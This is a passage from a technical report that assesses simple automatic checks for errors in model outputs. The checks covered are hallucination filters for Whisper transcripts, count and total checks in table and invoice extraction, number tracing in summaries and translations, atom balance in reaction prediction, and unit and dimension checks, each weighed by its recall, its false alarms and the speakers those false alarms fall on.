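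The measured benefit of a phrase list depends partly on what a study counts. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* reports that removing common hallucinated phrases from transcripts can lower the word error rate. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* reports the share of non-speech clips with invented text. With a list rebuilt from 1,200 of its own clips, that share fell only from 44.3% to 38.8% on one collection and from 76.1% to 75.4% on another.

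A list improves the word error rate with every invented word it removes, but a clip counts as clean only if no text is left. If the list removes "thank you" but leaves "so", the clip still contains a hallucination.

### A published filter

NVIDIA's source code for its *whisper_hallucinations* filter (2025) shows how such checks look in practice. The filter marks suspicious transcripts in data for training speech recognisers, and it has three tests:

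1. At most 40% of the words are distinct.
2. The longest word has at least 25 characters, or is at least four times as long as the next longest.
3. The whole transcript, without full stops, question marks and exclamation marks, matches a known phrase.

The code also accepts a limit on the character rate, but a comment marks this parameter as unused. Anyone who sets it gets no rate check and no warning.

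The program also flags the transcript "I know", because "know" is four times as long as "I". It flags "no no no" but passes "No no no", because it treats "No" and "no" as different words. An empty transcript, which is the right answer for a silent clip, makes the first test divide by zero, so an earlier step has to remove it.

Mistakes like these matter less in training data, where losing a few good clips does little harm, than in live captions, where deleting "I know" would be a real error. Zolkepli also argues that filtering has a hidden drawback for the next model. Developers often train new recognisers on Whisper's transcripts after removing the hallucinated ones. This cleans the data, but the new model never sees a noisy clip whose correct transcript is empty, so it doesn't learn to output nothing for noise either.

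### How many errors the checks catch in real speech

Most tests of these checks use noise or artificially damaged speech. To build a harder test, Barański and colleagues ran the seven recognisers on 119 hours of earnings calls with speakers from 27 countries. They ranked the clips by how much the recognisers' transcripts disagreed and took candidates for annotation from the top. Ten paid annotators listened to the recordings and marked any transcribed words with no phonetic connection to the audio. Two people labelled each clip independently, and a third settled disagreements. The dataset, HALAS, has 3,611 clips with labels for all seven recognisers.

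In *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026) used it to test ways of detecting hallucinations by Whisper large-v3, starting with single features that need no reference transcript.

| Feature | AUC |
| --- | --- |
| Characters per second | 68.2% |
| Perplexity according to GPT-2, an older language model | 66.0% |
| Fit between text and sound according to a forced aligner | 60.8% |
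| Presence of a stock phrase | 53.8% |
| Share of common words such as "the" | 50.9% |
| Repeated five-word sequences | 50.3% |

Simple division scored 68.2%, better than either feature that needs a second model, but this is still weak because guessing gives 50%. The phrase list scored 77.6% in a version that checked whether the phrase was also in the reference. There is no reference at run time, so the list loses most of its value.

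Combining features helped less than one might hope. The table gives the best F1 score for each approach.

| Detector | Needs a reference transcript | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whisper's three signals: log probability, compression ratio and no-speech probability | No | 23.6% |
| Language model as judge | No | 32.8% |
| Text features combined | No | 37.7% |
| Language model as judge | Yes | 58.7% |
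| Text features combined | Yes | 62.8% |
| Detector reading Whisper's internal states | No | 62.1% or 65.5% |

A program that flags every transcript provides a baseline for these scores. Its F1 score depends on the share of clips with hallucinations, which can be calculated from another detector's results. Barański and colleagues report that this detector had a precision of 50% and an accuracy of 84.5% on the same test clips. At 50% precision, it raised as many false alarms as correct ones, so its errors (false alarms plus misses) equal the number of hallucinations (correct alarms plus misses). Hallucinations therefore occurred in 15.5% of the clips, and flagging every transcript would give an F1 score of about 27%. Whisper's own three signals scored lower than that, and the combined text features scored only moderately higher.

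The language-model judge, Gemini 3.0 Flash, improved a good deal when its prompt included known Whisper hallucinations and ten examples, but only when it could also see the reference. A judge that reads only the transcript, like the invariant checks, can't determine whether somebody said "okay".

The last detector in the table is a small neural network that takes as input the numbers inside Whisper's decoder as it writes. It needs direct access to the model, and training it requires human labels. Jasiński and colleagues give its F1 score as 65.5% in the text but 62.1% in the table of test results and in their conclusions. The higher figure matches a result from cross-validation, in which they trained and tested on different parts of the training data, so 62.1% is more likely to be the true test score. The difference affects one of their claims, because the detector beats the text features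 that use a reference at 65.5% but falls just short of them at 62.1%.

The reference-based text classifier, the language model and the internal detector all missed the same 12% of hallucinations. Nearly all of these were single inserted words such as "was" or "The".

HALAS is a hard and in some ways unfair test for these checks. The annotators excluded clips without speech, so there was nothing for a silence check to detect. Barański and colleagues also removed loops before ranking the clips, to keep them from dominating the disagreement scores. Loops appear in about 1% of the transcripts on average, and in only 18 of the 3,611 by large-v3. The repetition check's AUC of 50.3% therefore reflects how rare loops are in this dataset and isn't evidence that the check misses them.

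The share of clips with obvious failures depends heavily on the kind of recording. Zolkepli searched several collections for clips with either six identical tokens in a row or words where Silero detected no speech. These two checks flagged 54.7% of clips from AudioSet, which consists of unedited YouTube sound, 0.39% from the earnings calls behind HALAS, and 0.01% from a collection of carefully read speech. Recordings already cut down to the speech have few obvious failures left, but the subtle ones remain. An engineer who tests a check on clean clips will therefore underestimate what it can do on raw audio, while testing on raw audio will overestimate what it can do on clean clips. Precision would also be lower in normal use, where errors are much rarer than in HALAS.

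Internal scores may be more informative in newer models. Waldendorf and colleagues tested Qwen-2-Audio and Voxtral-3B, two language models that accept speech. Using the models' average uncertainty per token to detect hallucinations gave F1 scores of 50% and 42% on parliamentary speeches, and 58% and 55% on noisier phone calls. But the labels came from an automatic rule that found only 44% of the hallucinations people had marked in a sample. The rule was designed to be precise, so it probably picked out the most blatant errors, which are easier to detect.

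### Models that learn to stay quiet

Another remedy is to train the recogniser on noise with an empty transcript, which reduces invented text but can also make the model miss real speech. A Malay version of Whisper trained this way wrote words on only 9.3% of Zolkepli's non-speech sounds, against 89.9% for large-v3. But it also recovered only 41.1% of phrases that were actually spoken, against 69.8% for large-v3, and returned nothing for 58% of the clips with repeated speech.

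*Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* reports the same trade-off with a different method, which removes part of the decoder's internal signal while it runs. The strongest setting for large-v3 cut hallucinations on non-speech clips to 0.85% on average, but it rejected more than 10% of audiobook speech.

Zolkepli added synthetic recordings of a voice saying "thank you for watching" and similar phrases, so that the model had to learn when the phrases were really spoken. The best resulting model wrote words on 2.4% of room-tone clips instead of 61.9%, and it recovered 82.7% of spoken phrases. On real recordings without speech, it still wrote words 47.8% of the time, and it became less accurate in many other languages.

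An empty transcript has no loops or stock phrases and a character rate of zero, so it passes every check described so far except a lower limit on speech rate. A team that switches to a model that outputs less text should also add a check that raises an alarm when a voice detector finds several seconds of speech but the transcript has few words or none.

### Who bears the false alarms

Limits on speech rate and repetition are based on typical speakers, so their false alarms affect people who speak differently. An upper limit on rate flags people who talk fast. Repetition checks flag people who stammer, and they can also wrongly flag Malay, which forms many plurals by doubling the noun. Voice detectors miss people who whisper.

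The best evidence on whose transcripts contain hallucinations comes from *Careless Whisper* (2024), by Koenecke, Choi and colleagues. In 2023, they ran 13,140 clips of interviews with 437 people through OpenAI's Whisper service. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Whisper invented phrases or whole sentences in 1.7% of clips from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of clips from the others.

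Of the transcripts with hallucinations, 38% contained something harmful, such as invented violence, false details about a person's health or family, or a link to a website. One speaker described a boy who was going to take an umbrella, and Whisper added a "terror knife" and several killings. Only 8% contained text that imitates videos and websites, so a list of phrases like "thanks for watching" would probably have caught few of these errors.

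Koenecke and colleagues found the hallucinations by transcribing each clip twice and looking for differences, so they missed any that came out the same both times. When they tested Whisper again in December 2023, only 12 of the 187 clips that had caused hallucinations still did so, but nine of those 12 came from speakers with aphasia.

A limit on speech rate would have protected people with aphasia least. Their clips averaged 12 words in 15.5 seconds, or about 46 words a minute, while the other speakers' clips averaged 16 words in 7.8 seconds, or about 123 words a minute. With a limit of 250 words a minute, Whisper could add about 52 invented words to the average aphasia clip before exceeding the limit, but only about 16 to the average clip from the other speakers. A lower limit would catch more words invented during long pauses, but it would also flag many correct transcripts of people with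 aphasia, because on average 41% of each of their clips contained no voice, compared with 15% for the others.

Correct alarms can be unfair too, depending on what the system does next. *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* reports that compressing the smallest Whisper model to run on cheaper hardware made loops 3.5 to 6.7 times as common for speakers with Kanuri, Yoruba and Hausa accents. A repetition check would rightly flag those transcripts. If the system then deletes them, these speakers lose more of what they said than others do, whereas keeping the audio and transcribing it again or sending it to a person only delays their transcripts.

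An overall false-alarm rate can hide frequent false alarms for some groups of speakers. If slow speakers provide 1% of the test clips and a check flags all of those clips, the overall rate rises by at most one percentage point. Detecting this requires measuring the false-alarm rate separately for slow, fast, whispering and repetitive speakers, with enough correct transcripts from each group.

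## Checking counts, totals and numbers carried through a transformation

When a model translates a report, summarises it or converts its tables to another format, some properties must stay the same, such as the number of rows, the sum of a column or the figures in the text. A row count often has exactly one correct value, whereas a limit on speech rate has to allow for fast talkers.

### One table of 500 rows

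Suppose a language model copies a list of 500 payments from a PDF into a spreadsheet. Each row has a payment number, an amount and four other fields.

The simplest check compares the number of rows in the input and the output. If the model drops one of 500 rows, the output has 499 and the check fails. If the model also writes another row twice, the count is 500 again and the check passes. The total of the amounts then changes by the difference between the dropped amount and the repeated one, so checking the total catches the error unless those two amounts are equal. For membership fees with 20 equally common prices, they would be equal about one time in 20.

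If the model swaps the amounts of two payments, the count and the total both stay the same. The program can catch this by looking up each payment number in the source and comparing the whole row.

If the rows must stay in order, the program can use less computation by multiplying each amount by its row number and adding up the products. Swapping amounts a and b between rows i and j changes this weighted total by (i − j) × (b − a), which is zero only if the amounts are equal. But a changed total doesn't show which rows are wrong.

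| Check | What the program must know | Dropped row | Dropped row and repeated row | Two amounts swapped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Row count | Which lines are rows | Alarm | Pass | Pass |
| Total | How to read the amounts | Alarm, unless the amount is zero | Alarm, unless the amounts are equal | Pass |
| Weighted total | The order of the rows as well | Alarm, barring coincidences | Alarm, barring coincidences | Alarm |
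| Row by row | A unique key and how to read every column | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |

Computing time hardly matters here, since even the row-by-row comparison of 500 rows takes a fraction of a second. The drawbacks of the stronger checks are that they need more knowledge of the source and have more chances to raise a false alarm. The row-by-row check compares 3,000 cells. If it wrongly flags one correct cell in 10,000, it will raise a false alarm on 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 26%, of perfectly converted tables.

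A program that can read every cell of the source could also do the conversion without a language model. Checking counts and totals is therefore most useful when the program can read only part of the source, such as a last line that gives the number of payments and their sum.

Legitimate merging can break these rules. If the task includes combining part payments, the row count should fall but the total should stay the same. If it includes removing duplicates, both may fall, and the program should check that each payment number appears exactly once. Long PDF tables often repeat their header on every page or end a page with a subtotal, so counting lines gives too many rows.

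### Totals printed in the document

Government budgets suit this kind of check because they print totals at several levels. In *Information Extraction From Fiscal Documents Using LLMs*, Aggarwal, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract the tables from seven volumes (1,054 pages) of budget documents from the Indian state of Karnataka. A program then added up the smallest budget items and compared each sum with the printed total above them. The two matched in 1,304 of 1,634 checks (80%). The program also compared totals that appear in two different tables, and 648 of 677 pairs agreed (96%). The sums probably failed more often because a single misread item makes the whole sum wrong.

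Each failure came with its page, row and year, so a person could find it in the PDF. But nobody had a correct version of the whole dataset, so the recall and false-alarm rate are unknown. The same is true of *Invoice Information Extraction* (2025), which reports arithmetic errors in 5% of one extractor's outputs and 20% of another's. The first extractor may be more accurate, but an extractor can also make fewer arithmetic errors by leaving more fields blank.

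Hemmer, Coustaty and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents*, extracted prices, taxes and totals from two public collections of receipts, CORD and SROIE. They had correct answers to compare against, so their results show how many errors the checks catch. One check required every extracted value to appear word for word in the receipt's text, which a character-recognition model had produced. The other required the amounts to add up to within 0.5%. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages for Ministral-8B, a small language model that they had trained on the task. A record counts as wrong if any of its fields is wrong.

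| Receipts | Check | Wrong records flagged | Correct records flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CORD | Values appear in the text | 0 of 26 | 0 of 74 |
| CORD | Amounts add up | 12 of 26 | 3 of 74 |
| SROIE | Values appear in the text | 113 of 276 | 16 of 56 |
| SROIE | Amounts add up (records that passed the text search) | 48 of 163 | 1 of 40 |

On CORD, the arithmetic check caught 46% of wrong records with a false-alarm rate of 4%. On SROIE, the two checks together caught 58%, but they also flagged 30% of the correct records, nearly all because of the text search. Hemmer and colleagues point out that such a search rejects values that the model reads correctly but the character recogniser doesn't. They report no significant problems from this in practice, but losing 16 of 56 correct records seems significant. A word-for-word search also rejects "1200" when the receipt has "1,200", which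 normalising the numbers first would avoid.

The arithmetic check raises false alarms on 3.5% of the hand-corrected CORD records and 4.5% of the SROIE ones. The most common reason was confusion between commas and full stops in numbers. Other receipts gave a discount only as a percentage, had unreadable amounts or contained the shop's own mistakes. The 0.5% tolerance allows for rounding, but it also lets through a one-euro error on a total of €208.80.

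Missing values are a bigger weakness. The program tests an equation only if every field in it has a value, and it calculates some missing values itself. If a model extracts only the line items, the program calculates the total from them, so the two agree. Before training, Ministral-8B got no CORD receipt completely right, yet a quarter of its records passed both checks. A monitor should therefore report how many equations it could test as well as how many failed.

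Hemmer and colleagues also ran another model, Pixtral-12B, 16 times on each CORD receipt and kept an answer that passed. The number of receipts with a passing answer rose from 44 to 83 out of 100, but the number with a completely correct answer rose only from two to three. Repeated attempts gave the model more chances to produce a wrong record whose numbers happened to agree.

### Right number, wrong field

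Searching for a value in the source can only catch errors that aren't on the page. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, report how many extracted values were wrong and how many were missing from the page, which puts a ceiling on the recall of such a search. Even if every missing value was wrong, the search could have caught at most:

| Documents | Wrong values by Qwen3.6-27B | Wrong values by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
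| --- | --- | --- |
| Real invoices | 30% | 29% |
| Synthetic invoices | 13% | 4% |
| Advertising order forms | 6% | 6% |

In the other errors, the model filled a field with the wrong value from the page. In one example, it gave the time of printing as the date of issue, and in another it confused the sender with the recipient.

Jin and colleagues also tested whether amounts added up and whether account numbers had valid check digits. They found that these checks contributed little, because most errors were well-formed values and the documents contained no numbers with check digits. Their full system did much better, with an AUC of at least 91%. But it relies on a learned model of where fields usually appear on a page, and its best version adds a second extraction model.

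Check digits may still be valuable on payment documents because they can expose a misread digit even when the program can't read the source, as with a poor scan. But if an invoice shows both the supplier's and the customer's account numbers, the model can pick the wrong one and still pass the check.

### Tracing each number to the source

Summaries and answers written in prose have no columns to add up, but a program can still check where their numbers come from:

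1. Find every number in the output, including words such as "million" or "percent".
2. Convert each to a plain value, so that "€2.5 million" becomes 2,500,000 euros.
3. Do the same for the source.
4. Raise an alarm for any number in the output that has no match in the source.

A summary may leave numbers out, so the check only tests whether each number in the summary appears in the source. For a translation or a format conversion, it should also flag source numbers that are missing from the output.

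*Applicability of Large Language Models and Generative Models for Legal Case Judgement* (2024) measures a summary's consistency by the share of its numbers that also appear in the source. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025) proposes building the comparison into the software that displays a language model's answers. The software marks a number as verified only after matching it to the source data, so a made-up figure can still appear, but without the mark.

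Step 2 is harder than it looks. Jin and colleagues treat the last comma or full stop as a decimal separator if one or two digits follow it, and delete all other commas and full stops. This rule reads both "1,234.50" and "1.234,50" correctly. But it turns a weight of 1.250 kg into 1250, so the program would accept an output of 1250 kg, which is wrong by a factor of a thousand. Their rule for dates ignores the order of day and month, which avoids false alarms on foreign formats but treats 3 April and 4 March as the same day.

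Even with perfect conversion, a correct summary can contain numbers that aren't in the source. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, therefore accept four kinds of match: identical values, values within 5%, values that can be calculated from others, and equivalent dates. For example, 2,487,000 can become "approximately 2.5 million", and quarterly revenues of $1.2 billion and $1.3 billion can become $2.5 billion for the half-year.

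Each allowance lets more errors through. With a 5% tolerance, €4.60 matches €4.50, and 1950 also matches 2024 if the program treats years as ordinary numbers. Rounding the source number to the precision of the output is stricter. An output of "2.5 million" then matches any source number from 2.45 to 2.55 million, but "€4.60" no longer matches €4.50.

Allowing derived figures weakens the check because there are so many of them. The financial articles that Katwe and colleagues used contain about 11 numbers each, which form 55 pairs. If the program accepts the sum, the difference and both ratios of every pair, it adds 220 permitted values. With a 5% tolerance around each, a wrong number will often match one by accident. It is safer to accept only calculations that make sense for the task, such as adding up the quarters of one year.

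Katwe and colleagues show that a combined score for names, relations and numbers ranks 16 summarisation systems somewhat as people do (correlation 0.66). They don't report the recall or false-alarm rate of their number matching. The combined score needs a reference summary, so it can't run on live outputs, although the matching step could.

False alarms can also distort comparisons between models. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) looks for values and claims in a model's output that can't be traced to its input, and sorts them into three levels by how easy they are to detect. At one level, a program extracts figures such as "3.3 billion" and searches for them in the input. At the third level, the method misclassified faithful paraphrases as hallucinations. As a result, the original model and a version fine-tuned on financial text had about the same measured hallucination rate, even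 though they behaved very differently.

### Numbers in translation

Translated numbers often look different from the originals. In Chinese, large numbers use a unit of 100 million, so a literal "134 hundred-millions" becomes "13.4 billion" in English. A check that searches the translation for "134" would wrongly flag the correct answer. Models also make mistakes in this conversion. *Investigating Numerical Translation with Large Language Models* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) shows Llama 3.1 8B turning this figure into 3.4 billion. The nine models tested averaged about 80% accuracy on numbers with such large units. All of these models are now old, but *As Easy as 1, 2, 3* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) had already found that major commercial systems failed many number tests.

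The program should check employee numbers and phone numbers separately, comparing them as text, because every digit has to stay as it is and even an added comma is an error. A translation can also contain all the right numbers but swap their roles, as when one model translated "five out of six unsafe signals" as six out of five.

The best evidence on false alarms comes from *SALTED* (2022), in which Raunak, Post and Menezes wrote detectors for rare translation errors. Their number detector allows changes of separator, time format and date format, as well as numbers written as words. On 250,000 sentences translated from English to German, it raised 67 alarms, of which 62 were correct. Its precision was therefore 92.5%, with about one false alarm per 50,000 sentences. The false alarms came from unusual fractions, such as "1.1/2 hours". Raunak and colleagues deliberately sacrificed recall for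 precision and didn't measure how many errors the detector missed.

They reached high precision by testing and narrowing the rules, a process they describe in detail for a detector of wrong units. In the first version, 72% of alarms were correct. Many of the false alarms came from expressions such as "missed by a mile", so they limited the check to units that follow a number, which raised precision to 94%. Adding missing translations to the word list raised it to 100% on a sample of 100 alarms.

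Whether some alarms are false depends on what the client wants. Raunak and colleagues count "10 miles" translated as "16 km" as an error because they don't trust a translation model to convert units reliably. A publisher adapting a travel guide for German readers might require the conversion, and the check would then have to recalculate the converted distance.

A learned quality model could not replace these rules. Raunak and colleagues used COMET-QE, which estimates translation quality without a reference, to score a million translations that included 100 confirmed unit errors. Only three of those errors were among the 100,000 lowest-scoring translations, while a random selection of that size would have contained about ten.

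Two studies went further and had a program correct the numbers, with opposite results. Tang and colleagues used a language model to find matching numbers in the source and translation, and a conversion program to replace the wrong ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on large units rose from 74% to 96% in translations into Chinese. *Analysis of Numerical Localisation in LLM Translations* (Kaye, 2026) used text patterns to find numbers, dates and times in translations between English and German, and a date-parsing library to convert them. Average accuracy fell from 50% to 27%.

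Both studies report only the change in accuracy, so the recall and false-alarm rate of the detection step are unknown. But Kaye had to leave medical documents out of the test on times because the text patterns used for detection mistook their many titration ratios for times of day.

### Length and repetition in translation

A translation that is much shorter than its source has probably lost something. A program can check for this by dividing the translation's length by the source's and raising an alarm if the ratio is outside a set range. *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (2026) uses a range of 0.8 to 1.2 for literary documents and sends anything outside it for manual inspection.

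The accepted range of length ratios has to suit the two languages. If correct translations are usually 1.15 times as long as the source, a translation that omits 30% of the text has a ratio of 0.805 and passes, while a correct but wordy one with a ratio of 1.25 fails. The check can also miss omissions in long documents, because losing one paragraph in a hundred changes the ratio by only about 1%. Counting paragraphs would catch that loss, provided the translator isn't allowed to merge them.

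Language models also omit the most in long documents. *Source-primed Multi-turn Conversation Helps Large Language Models Translate Documents* (2025) reports that when a model translated the ten longest test documents in one go, the results were clearly shorter than the reference translations. *Extending Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation to Book-Length Documents* (2025) found that omissions and additions rise sharply with length in many open-weight models.

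There may be few errors left for a length check to catch on single sentences. In *Benchmarking Arabic--Russian Machine Translation* (2026), 48% of the translations from mT5-small, a small fine-tuned model, were too short, but language models given a few examples made almost no length or repetition errors.

None of these studies measures the recall or false-alarm rate of a length check. *Failure-Aware Long-Form Translation* (2026) describes a system in which checks for omissions and leftover source text can trigger a retry or a fallback, but its evaluation tests whether the system responds as designed, not whether the alarms are correct.

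Some older figures exist for repetition. In *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022) had professional translators label 3,415 German–English translations that various detectors had marked as suspicious. Of these, 294 were hallucinations, defined as translations with content detached from the source, and 86 of the hallucinations were repetitive. A simple rule compares the most frequent four-word sequence in the translation with the most frequent one in the source, and flags the translation if its sequence occurs at least two more times. The rule therefore allows for repetition in the source, which a check on a transcript alone can't do.

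The rule flagged 32 translations, all of them repetitive hallucinations, but it caught only 37% of the repetitive hallucinations and 11% of all hallucinations in the sample. Another rule flagged identical translations of different sentences. Of the 47 it flagged, only 10 were hallucinations and 18 were correct. The translation model's average log probability worked better than either rule. Whisper differs in that the phrases it invents often have a high probability.

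Language models make subtler additions. Vasileva and Sim (2026), in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, give an example in which the source mentions "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" and the Dutch translation names North Korea. The sentence is fluent, and the addition is too short for a length check to detect. A length check would catch some of their other examples, such as one in which a model given only "1/3" added a note that a fraction needs no translation.

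### Atoms in a chemical reaction

Some models predict the products of a chemical reaction, and the law of conservation of mass provides a check on their predictions. The program counts the atoms of each element and adds up the electric charges on both sides, then compares the totals. For example, acetic acid (C₂H₄O₂) and methylamine (CH₅N) can form N-methylacetamide (C₃H₇NO) and water (H₂O). Each side has three carbon, nine hydrogen, one nitrogen and two oxygen atoms.

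In *Electron flow matching for generative reaction mechanism prediction obeying conservation laws*, Joung, Fong and colleagues (2025) tested two versions of Graph2SMILES, a model that writes molecules as strings of text. Both were trained on more than a million balanced reaction steps, but only 31.4% and 30.1% of their predictions kept all the atoms heavier than hydrogen. Only 14.3% and 17.3% also kept all the protons and electrons, so a balance check would have flagged most of the predictions.

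The check isn't valid for the many models that predict only the main product. For them, leaving out the water in the example above would be correct. The product still can't contain more atoms of any element than the starting materials, so a weaker check remains possible.

Joung and colleagues' own model, FlowER, can't violate conservation because it starts with a fixed set of atoms and predicts only how electrons move between them. All its predictions balance, but about 5% are invalid structures, including some with four bonds on an oxygen atom. Its first choice for a complete reaction pathway was right 88.8% of the time, compared with 92.0% and 89.2% for the two versions of Graph2SMILES. We can't calculate the recall of a balance check from these figures, because the conservation rates are for single steps and the accuracy figures are for whole pathways.

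A balanced prediction can be wrong because the same starting materials can often react in several ways. In one reaction that Joung and colleagues examined, an added chemical can either remove a proton from a molecule or attack another molecule. The two routes give different products but both conserve every atom, so a check on atom counts would never detect the wrong choice.

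## Checking units, dimensions and physical validity

Scientific outputs have to obey other physical rules besides conservation of mass. An energy can't be measured in metres, two atoms can't occupy the same space, and a ball can't gain energy by bouncing. Short programs can check many of these rules, but checking the ball's energy in a video first requires locating the ball.

### Dimensional analysis

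Every quantity in mechanics has a dimension built from mass, length and time, which a program can store as three exponents. Speed is a length divided by a time, so its exponents are (0, 1, −1). A joule is one kg·m²/s², so energy has the exponents (1, 2, −2). Temperature, electric current and amount of substance need exponents of their own, but the method stays the same:

1. To multiply two quantities, add their exponents. To divide, subtract them.
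2. To raise a quantity to a power, multiply its exponents by that power.
3. Before adding, subtracting or comparing two quantities, require equal exponents.
4. Require equal exponents on both sides of an equals sign.
5. Require exponents of zero inside a logarithm, an exponential or a sine.

Suppose a model has to calculate the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 3 m/s. The correct formula is ½mv², which gives 9 J.

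| Formula the model uses | Exponents (mass, length, time) | Value | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| mv | (1, 1, −1) | 6 kg·m/s | Alarm |
| mv² | (1, 2, −2) | 18 J | Pass |
| −½mv² | (1, 2, −2) | −9 J | Pass |
| ½mv² | (1, 2, −2) | 9 J | Pass |

A dimension check can reject mv as a formula for kinetic energy without having the right answer, because mv is a momentum. It passes mv², which is twice the right energy, because the missing ½ has no dimension. A wrong sign passes for the same reason, though a rule that kinetic energy can't be negative would catch it. Angles are also dimensionless, so a model can take the sine of 30 radians instead of 30 degrees and still pass. Torque and energy have the same dimensions, so the check can't detect when a model has calculated one instead of the other.

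Formulas with hidden units cause false alarms. The Cockcroft–Gault formula, which doctors use to estimate kidney function, begins by subtracting the patient's age from 140. A strict unit checker would reject this because it subtracts years from a plain number. The formula is fine if 140 is also in years, but someone has to specify that unit in the checker. Unit consistency is therefore a hard rule only when every constant has its proper unit.

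### Errors that keep the dimension

Milligrams and micrograms are both units of mass, so a dimension check misses the thousandfold error when a model confuses them. To catch it, the program has to keep the unit label as well as the dimension. It can then convert "50 mg" and "50 µg" to grams and find that they differ by a factor of 1,000. But if the model has calculated a new dose that isn't in the source, the program has nothing to compare it with.

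Checking against a plausible range can help in that case. Suppose the correct dose of a drug is always between 25 and 200 micrograms. The upper limit is eight times the lower one, so the check catches any error that multiplies or divides the correct dose by more than eight, including every thousandfold error. It catches a doubled dose only if the correct dose was above 100 micrograms.

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) tested range checks on tables of physical measurements, such as concrete strength and aircraft wing noise. Dong planted seven kinds of fault in 120-row samples and wrote a validator from the column descriptions. The validator flagged 92 of 140 faulty tables and none of 140 clean ones.

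That is a recall of 66% with no false alarms, but 80 of the faulty tables had faults that the validator had specific rules for, such as duplicated rows or negative values in a column that can't be negative. Another 40 had either two swapped columns or a column in which a fifth of the values were in a different unit. Dong's totals imply that the validator caught only 12 of these. It could detect these faults only when they put a value outside its stated range or below zero, or left a continuous column with only whole numbers.

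GPT-5.6 Terra, a language model that read each table four times, correctly identified the fault in 18 of the 28 tables that the validator missed. In one of them, a material contained three atoms whose radii differed by up to 135 picometres, but the table gave their average radius as 1.6 because someone had converted that value to ångströms. A short program could have caught this too, since the largest radius must be at least 135 picometres and the average at least 45. Range checks on single columns don't test relations like this one, and an engineer has to think of each relation in advance to write a check for it.

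Unit labels can't help when every copy of a number contains the same mistake. In another experiment, Dong used checks that require quantities to have units and require reported numbers to match their sources. The checks flagged all 49 reports that disagreed with their own data files or logs, but none of the 25 in which Dong had written a thousandfold or 5% error consistently into the log, the results and the report. Running the code again exposed most of these errors, but that can take a lot of computation if the code is a long simulation.

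### How often models get units wrong

Published error breakdowns rarely show how many wrong answers a unit check would catch. *PhysElite* (2026), a benchmark of olympiad physics problems, groups unit conversion errors with arithmetic mistakes. *CMPhysBench* (2025), which covers condensed matter physics, counts unit errors separately and reports that they make up less than 2% of all errors, based on categories assigned by GPT-4o.

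A dimension check might catch more than 2%, because it also catches some errors in other categories. For example, using mv for kinetic energy is a conceptual error, but it also gives an answer with the wrong dimension. In an example from *Physics* (2025), a benchmark of university problems, a model calculated an expectation value when the question asked for a probability. Probabilities are dimensionless, so the check would catch this error if the expectation value had a unit.

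Unit errors are more common in clinical calculations, where laboratories report the same substance in different units. In *From Scores to Steps*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) gave language models 940 clinical calculations and used another model to label the mistakes. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, unit conversion accounted for 204 of 2,460 labels, or 8%.

One answer can have several labels, so this isn't the share of wrong answers. The published accuracy figures imply that about 867 of the 940 answers contained a mistake. A check that caught every conversion error and nothing else would have caught at most 24% of these. That is a rough upper limit for one old model, and a dimension check would catch only some of the conversion errors. It would catch a creatinine level of 134 µmol/L entered as 134 mg/dL, because one unit measures the amount of a substance and the other its mass,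 but it can miss a conversion from grams to milligrams that uses the wrong factor.

People make the same mistakes when they write the reference calculators. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) lists more than 20 errors in the code of the benchmark that Wang and colleagues based their test on. One calculator multiplied by a conversion factor instead of dividing by it, an error that a unit-tracking program would reject. Another used 548.66 instead of 584.66 as the molecular weight of bilirubin. That value is 6% too low, but it has the right unit and would fall within most plausible ranges.

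Newer models seem to make fewer dimensional errors. *AI Buckingham* (2026) describes a system that looks for scaling laws in engineering data and asks a language model for the dimensions of each variable. Letting the model revise its answer after a dimensional check raised the success rate by 52.5 percentage points for GPT-4o mini, 15.0 for GPT-4.1 mini and 2.0 for GPT-5 mini. The check also calls a language model, so it doesn't meet this report's definition of a cheap check.

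The errors that remain often keep the right dimension. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that stronger models usually apply the right physics but may miscalculate, give a familiar textbook result instead of the one the question requires, or answer with a different quantity. Answering with a different quantity is the most likely of these to change the dimension. In *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark based on theoretical physics research, the calculation errors include wrong signs and coefficients. Giving the models tools reduced calculation errors from 123 to 67 on the same 209 answers, but conceptual errors hardly changed, going from 70 to 75. In *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models* (2026), the remaining failures were unnecessary unit conversions and scores that were off by one band. Unit labels can expose the unnecessary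 conversions, but a clinical score has no unit to check.

### Unit checks on ordinary text

The closest thing to a direct test of unit checks is Zhang (2026), *Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers*. Zhang used a language model to rewrite sentences from scientific papers as 1,500 summaries, most of them with planted errors. A rule-based program then extracted the quantities from each original and its summary, matched them, and compared them using Pint, a Python library for units. It reported a unit error if the dimensions differed, and a scale error if the values differed by a factor of ten or more.

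The program's F1 score was 62% for unit errors and 61% for scale errors. Zhang doesn't give precision and recall separately, but for a given F1 score, recall is lowest when precision is perfect, and it then equals F1 / (2 − F1). The program therefore caught at least 45% of the unit errors and at least 44% of the scale errors.

The program's false alarms are a bigger problem. Zhang converted the quantities in correct summaries to other units, for example 95 °C to 368.15 K. The program accepted only 48.1% of these 181 correct restatements. Pint can do such conversions exactly, so most of the failures probably came from finding and pairing the quantities in the text.

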